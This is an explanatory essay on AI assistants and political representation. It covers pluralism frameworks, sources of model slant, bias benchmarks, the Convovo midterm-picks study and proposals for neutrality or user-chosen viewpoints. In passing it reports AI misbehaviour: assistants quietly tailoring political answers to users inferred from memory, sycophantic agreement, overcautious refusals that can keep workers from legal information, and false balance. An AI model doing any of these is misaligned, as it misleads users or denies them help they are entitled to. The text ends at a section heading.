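# Can AI assistants represent a wide range of political positions, and what stops developers from offering it?

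## What it means for an AI assistant to represent a political position

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to be useful in conversation. People ask assistants political questions, though it is hard to say how many do. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, Princeton, 2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the pollsters asked.

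A language model can write from many political positions, but the leading companies each sell a single assistant with a single default, which they want to be neutral. They could instead offer an assistant that sets out every side of a question each time, or one with a political setting that the user controls. Or there could be many assistants with openly different politics, roughly as there are newspapers. People who want an assistant to "represent" conservatives or socialists can mean quite different things by the word, so it helps to clarify it before comparing these options.

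### Four senses of "represent"

Take a question on which people really do divide: should the minimum wage rise?

An assistant can describe a political position without taking a side. For example, if a user asks what supporters of a minimum wage rise believe, the assistant can report their view that full-time work should cover basic living costs, and that an employer with few local rivals can get away with paying less than the work is worth. The description has to be accurate, and supporters are probably the best judges of that, since a summary can misrepresent their view even if every sentence in it is true.

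An assistant can also defend a position. If a student preparing for a debate asks for the best case against a minimum wage rise, the assistant can argue that employers will cut hours, small shops will stop hiring teenagers, and a tax credit would reach poor families more directly. People don't take this as the assistant's own opinion, just as they don't assume a speechwriter believes every speech. The assistant is judged on the quality of the speech and on whether it would write an equally good one for the student on the other team. This is usually called even-handedness, which means treating matching requests from opposed political sides with equal willingness and quality.

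Answering as someone who holds the position is harder. The user gives the model a persona, which is a description of a person or role to answer as, such as a restaurant owner in rural Ohio who votes Republican. The model answers in the first person and has to stay convincing when the conversation moves to tipping, unions or overtime. The standard is fidelity, meaning how closely the imitated position matches what the people who hold it say and would accept. Some Republican restaurant owners favour a higher minimum wage, so a persona that recites the party line every time is a stereotype, even if it sounds fluent.

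Finally, an assistant can represent a position by acting for the people who hold it, as a lawyer acts for a client. Assistants now work as agents that search, write and send messages with little supervision. A campaign against low pay might ask one to draft comments on a proposed wage rule, find sympathetic legislators and request meetings. The campaign cares less about whether the assistant can write a stirring speech than about whether it looks as hard for helpful evidence as it would for the restaurant owners' association.

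### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers use a more formal vocabulary, most of which comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). "Alignment" means getting AI systems to behave in line with human intentions and values. The paper defines three ways a model could be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable views on a question in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the minimum wage, an Overton-pluralistic model sets out the case for raising it, leaving it alone, letting regions set their own, and abolishing it, if all of those count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable when there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or when significant swaths of the population would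 agree with it. Under the second criterion, a popular belief with poor evidence counts as reasonable unless someone adds a further restriction. They acknowledge that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, and suggest that a model might state how much support each view has.

Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from whichever viewpoint the user or developer requests. For example, a model asked about raising the minimum wage would argue against it when told to answer as a free-market economist and for it when told to answer as a trade unionist. The model receives a question together with an attribute, such as a school of thought or a group of people, and its response must be consistent with that attribute or follow from it. Somebody still has to decide which attributes to allow. Steering also risks what Sorensen and colleagues call "flattening", where the model leaves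 out more of what people think as the label that covers them gets broader.

Distributional pluralism means giving different answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. For a question x, a possible answer y and a population G, the condition is roughly

P(the model answers y to x) ≈ P(a member of G answers y to x).

If 60% of a country wants a higher minimum wage, an assistant that mirrors public opinion should favour one in about sixty out of a hundred fresh conversations. This would be an odd way to serve one person, since the view each user got would depend on chance. It makes more sense for simulating a population or trying out a survey before paying for it, the uses Sorensen and colleagues had in mind. They also ask which population a product like ChatGPT would represent, and leave the question open.

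A model can match a population overall and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show this in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with an invented example, adapted here to wages. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second want a wage rise. A model that gives 20% for the first and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right but is off by 60 points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani also argue that researchers often show that a model's answers vary and then claim that it represents people, when the variation might not match anyone's views. They sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism tested and by whose opinions the researchers compared the model with. Only four of the resulting 38 entries concerned Overton pluralism, the kind that a neutral assistant presumably needs most.

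The two vocabularies partly overlap. Overton pluralism means describing every reasonable side at once. Steerable pluralism covers writing in defence of a position and answering as someone who holds it. The pluralism definitions do not cover acting on somebody's behalf, because all three concern a model's response to a query, whereas an agent does most of its work between the request and the result.

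### Where a default stance comes from

An assistant's answers may have a political slant even when nobody has asked for a particular viewpoint. This slant is the assistant's default stance, and it has at least five possible sources.

Developers first train a model on raw text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues documents rather than answering questions, and its continuations can reflect whatever mix of opinion is in the text. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that developers' own values can also enter through the filters they use to separate good text from bad.

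Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. Typically, workers rank the model's attempts or write better ones, and the model learns to produce what they favour. As Ziems and colleagues note, the technical literature calls these workers' judgments "human preferences", although a manager or client often decides which values the workers apply.

Some evidence suggests that post-training affects a model's political slant more than raw text does. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared base models with conversational ones on four measures. The conversational models leaned left on all four, while the base models were near the centre on political questionnaires and very mildly left on the rest. Rozado warns that base models' output often rambles, which could obscure a real slant. The models were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so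 the result is now dated.

Post-training may also change how much variety is left. According to *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, current methods of training models to follow instructions make them worse at taking on requested viewpoints and at matching the spread of opinion in a population. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, consider a similar loss less serious. In their analysis, the trained model gives longer answers, each combining most of the diversity that the base model would have spread over several. Both papers could well be right. A trained model asked about the minimum wage a hundred times may give the same balanced essay each time, which is good for a reader but useless to a pollster trying to measure the spread of opinion. Lake and colleagues' explanation does not account for the lost ability to take on a viewpoint,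 though, which is the loss that would matter to anyone who wants to choose an assistant's politics.

The remaining sources take effect after training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user writes anything. It might instruct the model to avoid discussing elections or to rely on some news outlets more than others. Users usually cannot see it.

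Web search may also tilt a model's answers. A model's training stops well before polling day (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026, *Inside AI's election news diet*), so anything current about a race has to come from pages that the model finds and selects. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election, in which researchers gave five models invented voter profiles and asked which party to support. For profiles with left-leaning policy views, the models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although Japan has other left-wing parties. The researchers traced this to the sources that the models could access. If they are right, a model can acquire a slant that no one trained into it.

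The last source is memory, the feature that lets an assistant carry over what it has learned about a user from earlier conversations. Just before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 American ChatGPT users ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice with memory off showed how much answers to the same question vary anyway. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations on average. This is quiet personalisation, which means adjusting political answers to what the system infers about a user without telling the user. It is therefore slightly misleading to speak of a single default stance for ChatGPT, since Democrats and Republicans who ask the same question get slightly different answers on average.

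### How researchers measure it

The oldest method is the forced-choice test, which makes a model pick one of a few fixed answers to a political question. Rozado gave each model three popular online questionnaires, ten times each. The method appeals mainly because its scores are easy to compare. But few users ask an assistant to choose from fixed answers, and the test makes a model agree or disagree when it would normally write several careful paragraphs. Some models also refuse to answer, as Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly did in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Small changes in wording matter too. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that rephrasing the instructions can reverse the ranking of models on tests of social bias.

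Researchers can instead let the model write freely and then judge the text, which is much closer to what users see. Since there may be thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model. Rozado used one to label policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The Algorithms+Elections Project used two, from rival companies, and hid from both which answers came from accounts with memory switched on. The judge may have a slant of its own, in which case answers that share it will look neutral. Using two judges helps only if their errors differ. Sakhawat and colleagues cite work in which even strong AI judges did no better than chance on many complicated cases.

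Rozado also tried a method that needs no judge, which was to count two-word phrases that one party uses in Congress far more than the other does. The conversational models' text was closer to the Democrats'. Rozado notes that "minimum wage" and "gun violence" may be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget", in which case a model that writes ordinary prose would use more of the Democrats' phrases.

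The third option is to show the same answers to readers from across the political range and ask which way each one leans, or whether it treats their side fairly. These judgments are arguably what a company should measure if it wants users of every party to trust its product. But collecting them is slow and expensive, and models change every few months. Raters' own politics also affect their judgments, so an accurate sentence can strike half of them as biased. And they are poor at noticing what an answer leaves out unless they know the subject.

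These methods tend to reduce a model to one position on a line, which reveals little about how many views it covers. A model could score exactly in the centre by refusing to discuss wages, or by giving one lukewarm compromise. Sakhawat and colleagues report that models that covered more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

### The Convovo study

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the result can depend on the researcher's vantage point. Convovo, a research and design studio under the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, on the coming US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's report of the findings. The researchers used the API, which lets other companies build the models into their own products. They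 asked both models whom to vote for in each of nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Both models could search the web.

Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. They agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Each model's preference was weaker in districts that heavily favored the other party, but it did not reverse. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. An early version of Grok had leaned moderately left in Rozado's ranking, published in January 2025, though that ranking used quite different measures.

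The headline figures of 97% Democrats for GPT and 92% Republicans for Grok leave out refusals, along with a few answers that named an independent or minor candidate. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through Convovo's published data, which cover 479 races with three attempts at each, or 1,437 answers per model. GPT declined 313 times and Grok 375 times. GPT named Democrats in 1,082 of its 1,111 major-party picks, and Grok named Republicans in 952 of its 1,038. Of all 1,437 answers, GPT named a Democrat about 75% of the time and Grok a Republican about 66%. Both results are still very lopsided, but Grok's is well below the figure in IBTimes UK's headline, *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

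The two differed so much partly because they read different sources. Grok's search results included nonpartisan sites, but also a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to look up healthcare and abortion, while Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes and crime. These habits may depend on the question. When Miyazaki and Thompson traced what models read when voters asked about the Senate races, they found that Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times*.

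Parikh then switched search off for a sample of 30 races. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, the Republican in one, and declined the other five. Grok declined 27 and chose the Democrat in the remaining three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training, while Grok's comes from its searches. This seems fair for GPT but less certain for Grok, because refusing to choose doesn't show that a model has no lean, and three picks are too few to judge by. The test also changed more than search. As 林 points out, the researchers now supplied the candidates' names and parties, while the original question had given only the race. In the full set of 479 races under these conditions, Grok refused all three times in 441 and GPT in 43.

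Hidden instructions are another possible explanation for Grok. Every request to it carried about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh suspects these tokens are in effect a system prompt, but nobody outside the company knows what they contain.

When the researchers put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok consumer apps, both declined to answer. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default" and that the API does not reflect what its users experience. There is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely gives users an outright recommendation: when the Algorithms+Elections Project asked for voting advice in people's own ChatGPT accounts, its judges found one in only 2 of 576 answers. However, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*,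 reported the day before the vote that chatbots were recommending candidates, and Parikh got both apps to do so with simple prompts. The apps' choices largely matched those of their underlying models.

The app and the model behaved differently, so the politics of one can't be inferred directly from the other. The app's refusal covers requests for endorsements, but Parikh is concerned about questions that never mention a vote, such as which issues matter most this year or who has the better plan on wages. And a company that builds its own voter guide on the API gets the model without whatever makes the app decline.

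## The case for one assistant that sets out every side

The spokesperson who called ChatGPT "objective by default" was repeating a policy that OpenAI has defended in public since at least 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and that this "only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective". OpenAI's earlier *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) gives a separate reason, which is that people should be able to explore controversial ideas and make up their own minds without an assistant nudging them towards a worldview. Anthropic, which makes Claude, argues similarly in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that a model fails "to respect the user's independence" if it argues more persuasively for one side or won't engage with some arguments at all.

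The argument gets stronger as more people get political information from assistants. Someone who reads a partisan newspaper usually knows its politics and can buy another. An assistant answers in private, and a slight slant repeated over millions of conversations could push an electorate in one direction without anybody noticing. Companies also have self-interested reasons to offer neutral answers. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality just as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", and research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business suggests that more users trust a neutral answer.

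An assistant with a neutral default can still write one-sided work on request, such as a speech for a student preparing for a debate. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it, in terms that people who hold the view would recognise. A neutral default does rule out giving a Democrat and a Republican different answers to the same open question about the minimum wage. OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it instructions, but says that these controls "don't change the facts".

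Anthropic tries to make Claude set out every side partly through its system prompt and partly through training that rewards answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This standard covers only Anthropic's own products, so a business that builds on Claude can configure it to reflect the business's own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

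### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that assistants should aim for neutrality, meaning that they don't favour some political viewpoints over others, even though they think no assistant can reach it. Some of their premises are better than others.

Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so an assistant that practises it has already taken a position, but this only slightly weakens the case for a neutral assistant. Nearly everyone who argues about the minimum wage accepts that the other side may speak, and an assistant that is neutral among all those people gives its users most of what they could want. Fisher and colleagues more or less grant this when they discuss alternative views, saying that some kinds of neutrality may be possible for anyone who accepts the underlying values.

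They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are a position too. This objection applies to an assistant that always recommends a compromise. If it answered every wage question with "a modest rise, phased in slowly", it would be a centrist. An assistant that describes what each side believes doesn't have to take a centrist position, although it still has to choose which view comes first and how much space each one gets.

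The premise about inaction seems stronger to me than either of these, at least as an argument against refusing.

Refusing to help with politics tends to favour whichever side is already ahead. If an assistant won't help with wage politics, a restaurant owners' association with paid lobbyists loses less than a group of dishwashers does. This objection seems weaker against an assistant that helps both. Equal help leaves the association ahead, but an assistant that tried to close the gap would be taking the dishwashers' side.

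Anyone can judge an answer's neutrality by reading it and comparing it with others. Fisher and colleagues overlook this when they argue that nobody could confirm neutrality because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hidden.

Fisher and colleagues give two technical reasons for calling neutrality impossible. The training data and the people who rate a model's answers have slants of their own, and a model's output varies at random, so even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer. Both are true of today's models, but they don't show that neutrality is impossible. Researchers may yet solve these problems, and an occasional slanted answer matters much less than a steady lean. Fisher and colleagues don't really need the claim of impossibility, because their practical advice rests on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality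 "can be a matter of degree". If so, a developer can move closer to neutrality or further from it, and should know the trade-offs of each step.

### Eight ways to approximate it

Fisher and colleagues describe eight approximations and rate each on five qualities: utility (the user gets helpful information), safety (nobody is harmed), clarity, fairness between viewpoints, and user agency (the user controls what information they see). The table shows their ratings, with the minimum wage as the example.

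| Approximation | What the user gets | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Safety, clarity, fairness | Utility, agency |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current minimum wage | Utility, safety, fairness | Clarity, agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Utility, fairness, agency | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label saying so | Utility, clarity, agency | Safety, fairness |
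| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | Utility, safety, clarity, fairness | Agency |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that shares the user's slant | Utility, clarity, agency | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A public account of the assistant's overall slant | Utility, clarity, agency | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different slants | Utility, fairness, agency | Safety, clarity |

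These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and some are debatable. By these ratings, every approximation fails on either safety or user agency, but none fails on both. The more an assistant lets people see what they ask for, the more likely it is to give them something harmful or misleading.

Refusal is the easiest approach to carry out, and users can tell when it has happened. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused when Convovo's researchers asked them whom to vote for. Refusal works tolerably for endorsements, but it frustrates people when their questions are harmless, and it can do real damage if a worker can't find out what the law entitles her to. It also has to be symmetrical, because a model that declines to criticise one party's wage policy but criticises the other's is biased. Avoidance can read as an endorsement, as when someone asks what the minimum wage should be and the assistant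 replies with the current figure.

Uniform neutrality has the best ratings, but it only guarantees consistency. An assistant that told every user to oppose a wage rise would satisfy it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe an assistant that combines uniform neutrality with reasonable pluralism, which is essentially Overton pluralism. This assistant gives everyone the same answer, which includes every reasonable view. Reflective neutrality is nearly the opposite, and the term "neutrality" barely fits it.

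### Maximum equal approval

A developer who wants to get closer to neutrality needs a way to tell which of two answers is more neutral. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes one in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Stray first rejects some simpler standards. A model trained to have no effect on how people vote would learn to stop them from changing their minds even when they had good reason to, and it might hide information or lie to do so. Accuracy isn't enough either, since a careful selection of true facts can mislead.

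Stray would instead survey people on each side of an issue and ask whether an answer fairly includes their view, given that it may include other views too. The best answer is the one that the same percentage of people on every side approve, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

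Suppose an assistant has two draft answers about raising the minimum wage. Among supporters of a rise, 80% say the first draft treats their view fairly, but only 40% of opponents say the same of theirs. The second draft gets 60% from each side. If the sides are equally large, both drafts average 60% approval, so a company that cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. Under Stray's rule, it would choose the second draft, because the first gains approval among supporters by losing it among opponents.

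Taken literally, the rule would choose the 60/60 draft over one with 75% approval from supporters and 70% from opponents, even though both sides like the second draft better. Scoring each draft by its lower figure and choosing the highest score would fix this. The 80/40 draft would then score 40, the 60/60 draft would score 60, and the 75/70 draft would win with 70. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval "that all sides can reach simultaneously", which seems to fit this version.

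A harder problem is deciding what counts as a side, which somebody has to do before the survey starts. Because the rule uses the percentage of people who approve within each side, a small group carries as much weight as a large one. That protects minorities, but it can also give them a veto. If the few people who want to abolish all wage law count as a side, and they dislike every draft that takes their opponents seriously, their approval will always be the lowest figure and will decide which draft wins. Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal result, but defends it as a democratic default for when nobody has more specific knowledge.

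### Which views are reasonable?

Every version of the proposal depends on someone deciding which views to include. Fisher and colleagues take the phrase "reasonable pluralism" from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Anthropic asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI penalises one-sided answers where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". In practice, each company's staff, and the models they use as graders, decide whether there is consensus and which viewpoints are legitimate. A user whose view is excluded may never learn that any views were. In that respect, an assistant that promises every side can mislead users more than one that admits its own position.

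Most political questions mix disputes of fact with disputes of value, and an assistant should handle the two differently. Economists disagree about whether a particular wage rise would cost jobs, but that is a factual question, and an assistant should report what the evidence supports and how uncertain it is. Whether a country should accept some lost jobs in return for higher pay is a question of value, so the assistant should list the different views. Much of the argument over whether to raise the minimum wage is about its likely effects, even though the question sounds like one of value.

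A factual question can be politically controversial and still have a correct answer. Fisher and colleagues use "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example of a question that a fixed decision procedure handles badly, because people would classify it differently. The evidence shows that it is, and an assistant should say so while setting out several views on what to do about it. Fisher and colleagues also warn that the quality of information may differ between viewpoints. If it does, giving each viewpoint equal space means including worse information. Aiming for equal approval from each side has a similar weakness, because if many people on one side believe something false, an answer that corrects them will probably lose their approval.

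A model that learns to present both sides without learning when not to will probably produce false balance. In early 2025 Fisher and colleagues gave several models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they thought a direct answer was appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 69% of the time. That model is long obsolete, and the researchers' automatic labels matched human ones only 75% of the time, but any developer who rewards balance still faces the temptation to hedge. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an assistant state how much support each view has, which would help as long as the assistant distinguishes popular support from evidence.

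The boundary also depends on where the user lives. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the set of acceptable views vary with a stated group of people, rather than using one list for everyone. Sweden, for instance, has no statutory minimum wage and leaves pay to collective agreements. Having no legal minimum is a radical proposal in many countries but the status quo in Sweden.

### Measuring coverage

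Once somebody has settled on a list, checking an answer against it is fairly simple. Wu and Bodhwani use two fractions. Let H be the set of views that people hold and M the set of views in the model's answer:

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

The numerator of each fraction counts the views that appear in both sets. Coverage is therefore the share of people's views that the model produced, and validity is the share of the views it produced that people hold.

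Suppose people hold five views on the minimum wage: raise it, leave it alone, let regions set their own, abolish it, or replace it with a tax credit. A model gives the first three and adds a fourth, that each employer should draw its minimum wage by lottery. It has given three of the five views people hold, so coverage is 3/5, and three of its four answers are views people hold, so validity is 3/4. If the model adds six more proposals that nobody supports, coverage stays at 3/5 but validity drops to 3/10. If it gives only the case for a rise, validity is 1/1 but coverage is 1/5. Either measure alone is easy to game, so Wu and Bodhwani want both. They also want evaluators to remove duplicates, since a model can state one view in three ways and appear to have covered three.

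In real text, a person or a model has to judge whether two passages express the same view. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking an automatic judge against human judgments, especially for views that may be unfamiliar to it. They also point out that the score depends on who proposed the reference views and who decided they were defensible.

OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to sets of views based on human judgments, covering both broad social questions and specifically political ones. Sakhawat and colleagues reported that high coverage doesn't necessarily make a model look neutral, possibly because a fuller answer contains more for each reader to dislike than a bland one that leaves out most views. Stray's survey question could miss such omissions, because it asks people whether an answer includes *their* view. Supporters and opponents of a wage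 rise could both be content with an answer that never mentions the tax credit. A company that trains only for perceived fairness might end up with an assistant that covers fewer views.

### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can train a model directly to cover a range of views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this with small open models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a scoring rule rewards some more than others, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

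Fu and colleagues started from a large collection of everyday situations, each with a set of perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. Many of the perspectives repeated one another, so the researchers removed duplicates and made sure every situation had at least five distinct ones. They then trained a small model to estimate how similar two perspectives are in meaning.

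That similarity model pairs a perspective in an answer with one on the reference list only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough. It removes each pair from the pool, so one vague sentence can't get credit for covering several views. It also masks words that repeat the question, since these make unrelated perspectives look alike.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 16,000 example answers to teach it to list perspectives and then write a readable summary. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a group of answers to each question. Each answer could score up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for having few near-duplicates and 0.2 for correct format. Each score was then compared with the group's average. If the average was 1.0, an answer that scored 1.4 became more likely and one that scored 0.7 became less likely. A penalty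 kept the model from drifting too far from where it had started.

The table compares trained models with models that Fu and colleagues only told to cover many perspectives. The first column gives scores out of 100 from the researchers' own test, which estimates how strongly an answer implies each reference view. The other columns give scores from an adjusted version of OvertonBench, where 1 means full coverage.

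| Model | Own test | OvertonBench, all questions | OvertonBench, political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to cover many views | 27.3 | 0.337 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after training | 45.6 | 0.424 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4, told to cover many views | 39.2 | 0.441 | 0.376 |

The training clearly works, since Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, improved on every measure and gave several views without being asked. It also beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test, but that lead is less impressive because the test draws on the same collection as the training data. GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead overall on OvertonBench. It may matter more that no model got halfway to full coverage and all did worse on political questions than on social ones. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may well do better.

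The reward also lacks a term for validity. It counts coverage and penalises repetition, but it does not penalise a model for adding a distinct view that nobody holds. The reference views are another weakness because a language model wrote them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these views may favour the values of majority groups.

Answer length was partly a training problem. When the researchers dropped the reward for avoiding near-duplicates, answers kept growing after about twenty training steps, as the model added padding that might match more reference views. With the reward in place, length levelled off and coverage was no worse. But when they gave it the same weight as the coverage reward, the coverage score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 43.7. Even a concise list can be too much for someone who wanted two sentences, and Fisher and colleagues worry that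 covering every view overloads readers. An assistant could open with the main disagreement and offer the rest on request, but the choice of what to put first would then matter even more.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

Neither company measures coverage in this way. OpenAI's evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. On immigration, the charged conservative version says that "our country is being invaded", while the neutral one asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. A grading model then looks for five faults:

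- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than others when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing political questions without good reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors, the worst of which had scored 0.138. Models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, worse on charged ones, and worst on charged liberal ones. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times.

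The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But that total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, the same figure would allow bias in up to one in a hundred of the political ones. The evaluation also left out web search, where Convovo and the researchers in Japan found much of the slant they reported.

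Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that none of the five faults concerns accuracy. A model could misstate the research on wages to every user in a calm, balanced tone and still score well. Edwards thinks OpenAI is mostly addressing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the views its user appears to hold. That fairly describes much of the test, but uneven coverage is a fault of content, and it is the fault that matters most for an assistant meant to set out every side.

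Anthropic's evaluation uses pairs of requests. A pair might consist of a request for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and a request for the same kind of essay about a Republican one. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for arguments, stories and jokes. A grading model checks whether the two responses are equally deep, engaged and well supported. It also records how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

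In November 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, so Anthropic checked its verdicts against GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters on a similar task, though models that agree can both be wrong. They differed most over Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

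Scores have risen since. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals had fallen from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain came from humorous stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user. The figure without a system prompt is useful because it is closer to what outside businesses get when they build on the model. But with scores this near the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes good models very well.

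A high score also doesn't rule out one-sided answers to open questions, because the test measures only whether a model argues equally well for either side when asked. A separate measure tracks how often a model acknowledges the other side, and in 2025 the best model did so in only 46% of responses. That figure is hard to interpret, since a student who asks for a debate speech may not want it to concede the opponent's points.

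Tests by outsiders give a more mixed picture. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study done before Sweden's election this autumn. Researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parties' positions. No party was a clear favourite. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. Grok differed markedly from the other models on migration, crime and gender, although an earlier Grok had scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Most of the models tended to land near the middle of Swedish politics. That is reassuring about party bias, but a model can land there by arguing for the left on some issues and the right on others, without setting out both sides of any issue.

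## The case for letting users choose an assistant's politics

A balanced answer can leave a user without the help she wanted. She might read four views on the minimum wage, find merit in each, and ask the assistant what she personally should think. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist who also does paid consulting for Meta, argues that the assistant should then offer her a set of labelled viewpoints and let her pick one.

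Hall considers two alternatives to letting users choose. The assistant could refuse to go beyond a neutral summary, but Hall doubts this would work for long, because developers want models to be helpful and users dislike refusals. Or it could guess users' politics from past conversations and quietly tailor its answers to them. Hall's example is a question about restricting gender-affirming medical care for minors. A model that has inferred that a user supports trans inclusion gives her the best case against restrictions. She agrees, and never learns that several European countries have tightened their guidelines. Knowing that might not have changed her mind, but it would have better prepared her to talk to someone who disagrees.

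People who ask about politics may be ambivalent, angry or just testing the assistant, so it is hard to tell what they want. A model that tries to guess also tends to drift towards agreeing with them. Hall points to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI quickly withdrew after users found it far too agreeable. If the user declares a viewpoint, the model doesn't have to guess. This doesn't get rid of sycophancy entirely, since a socialist who picks the socialist answer still hears what she already thinks, but she knows that she asked for that answer.

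Hall also appeals to an older argument about free speech. In a 1919 Supreme Court dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of an idea's truth is whether it can win acceptance in competition with other ideas. John Stuart Mill warned that anyone who "knows only his own side of the case" knows little even of that. Hall concludes that when an assistant has to answer from some viewpoint, the user should choose it.

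Holmes's argument supports that conclusion better than Mill's does. A libertarian who always asks for the libertarian answer has chosen freely but still knows only one side. Mill's warning therefore favours menus that also show people views they didn't ask for.

### Hall's prototype and three designs

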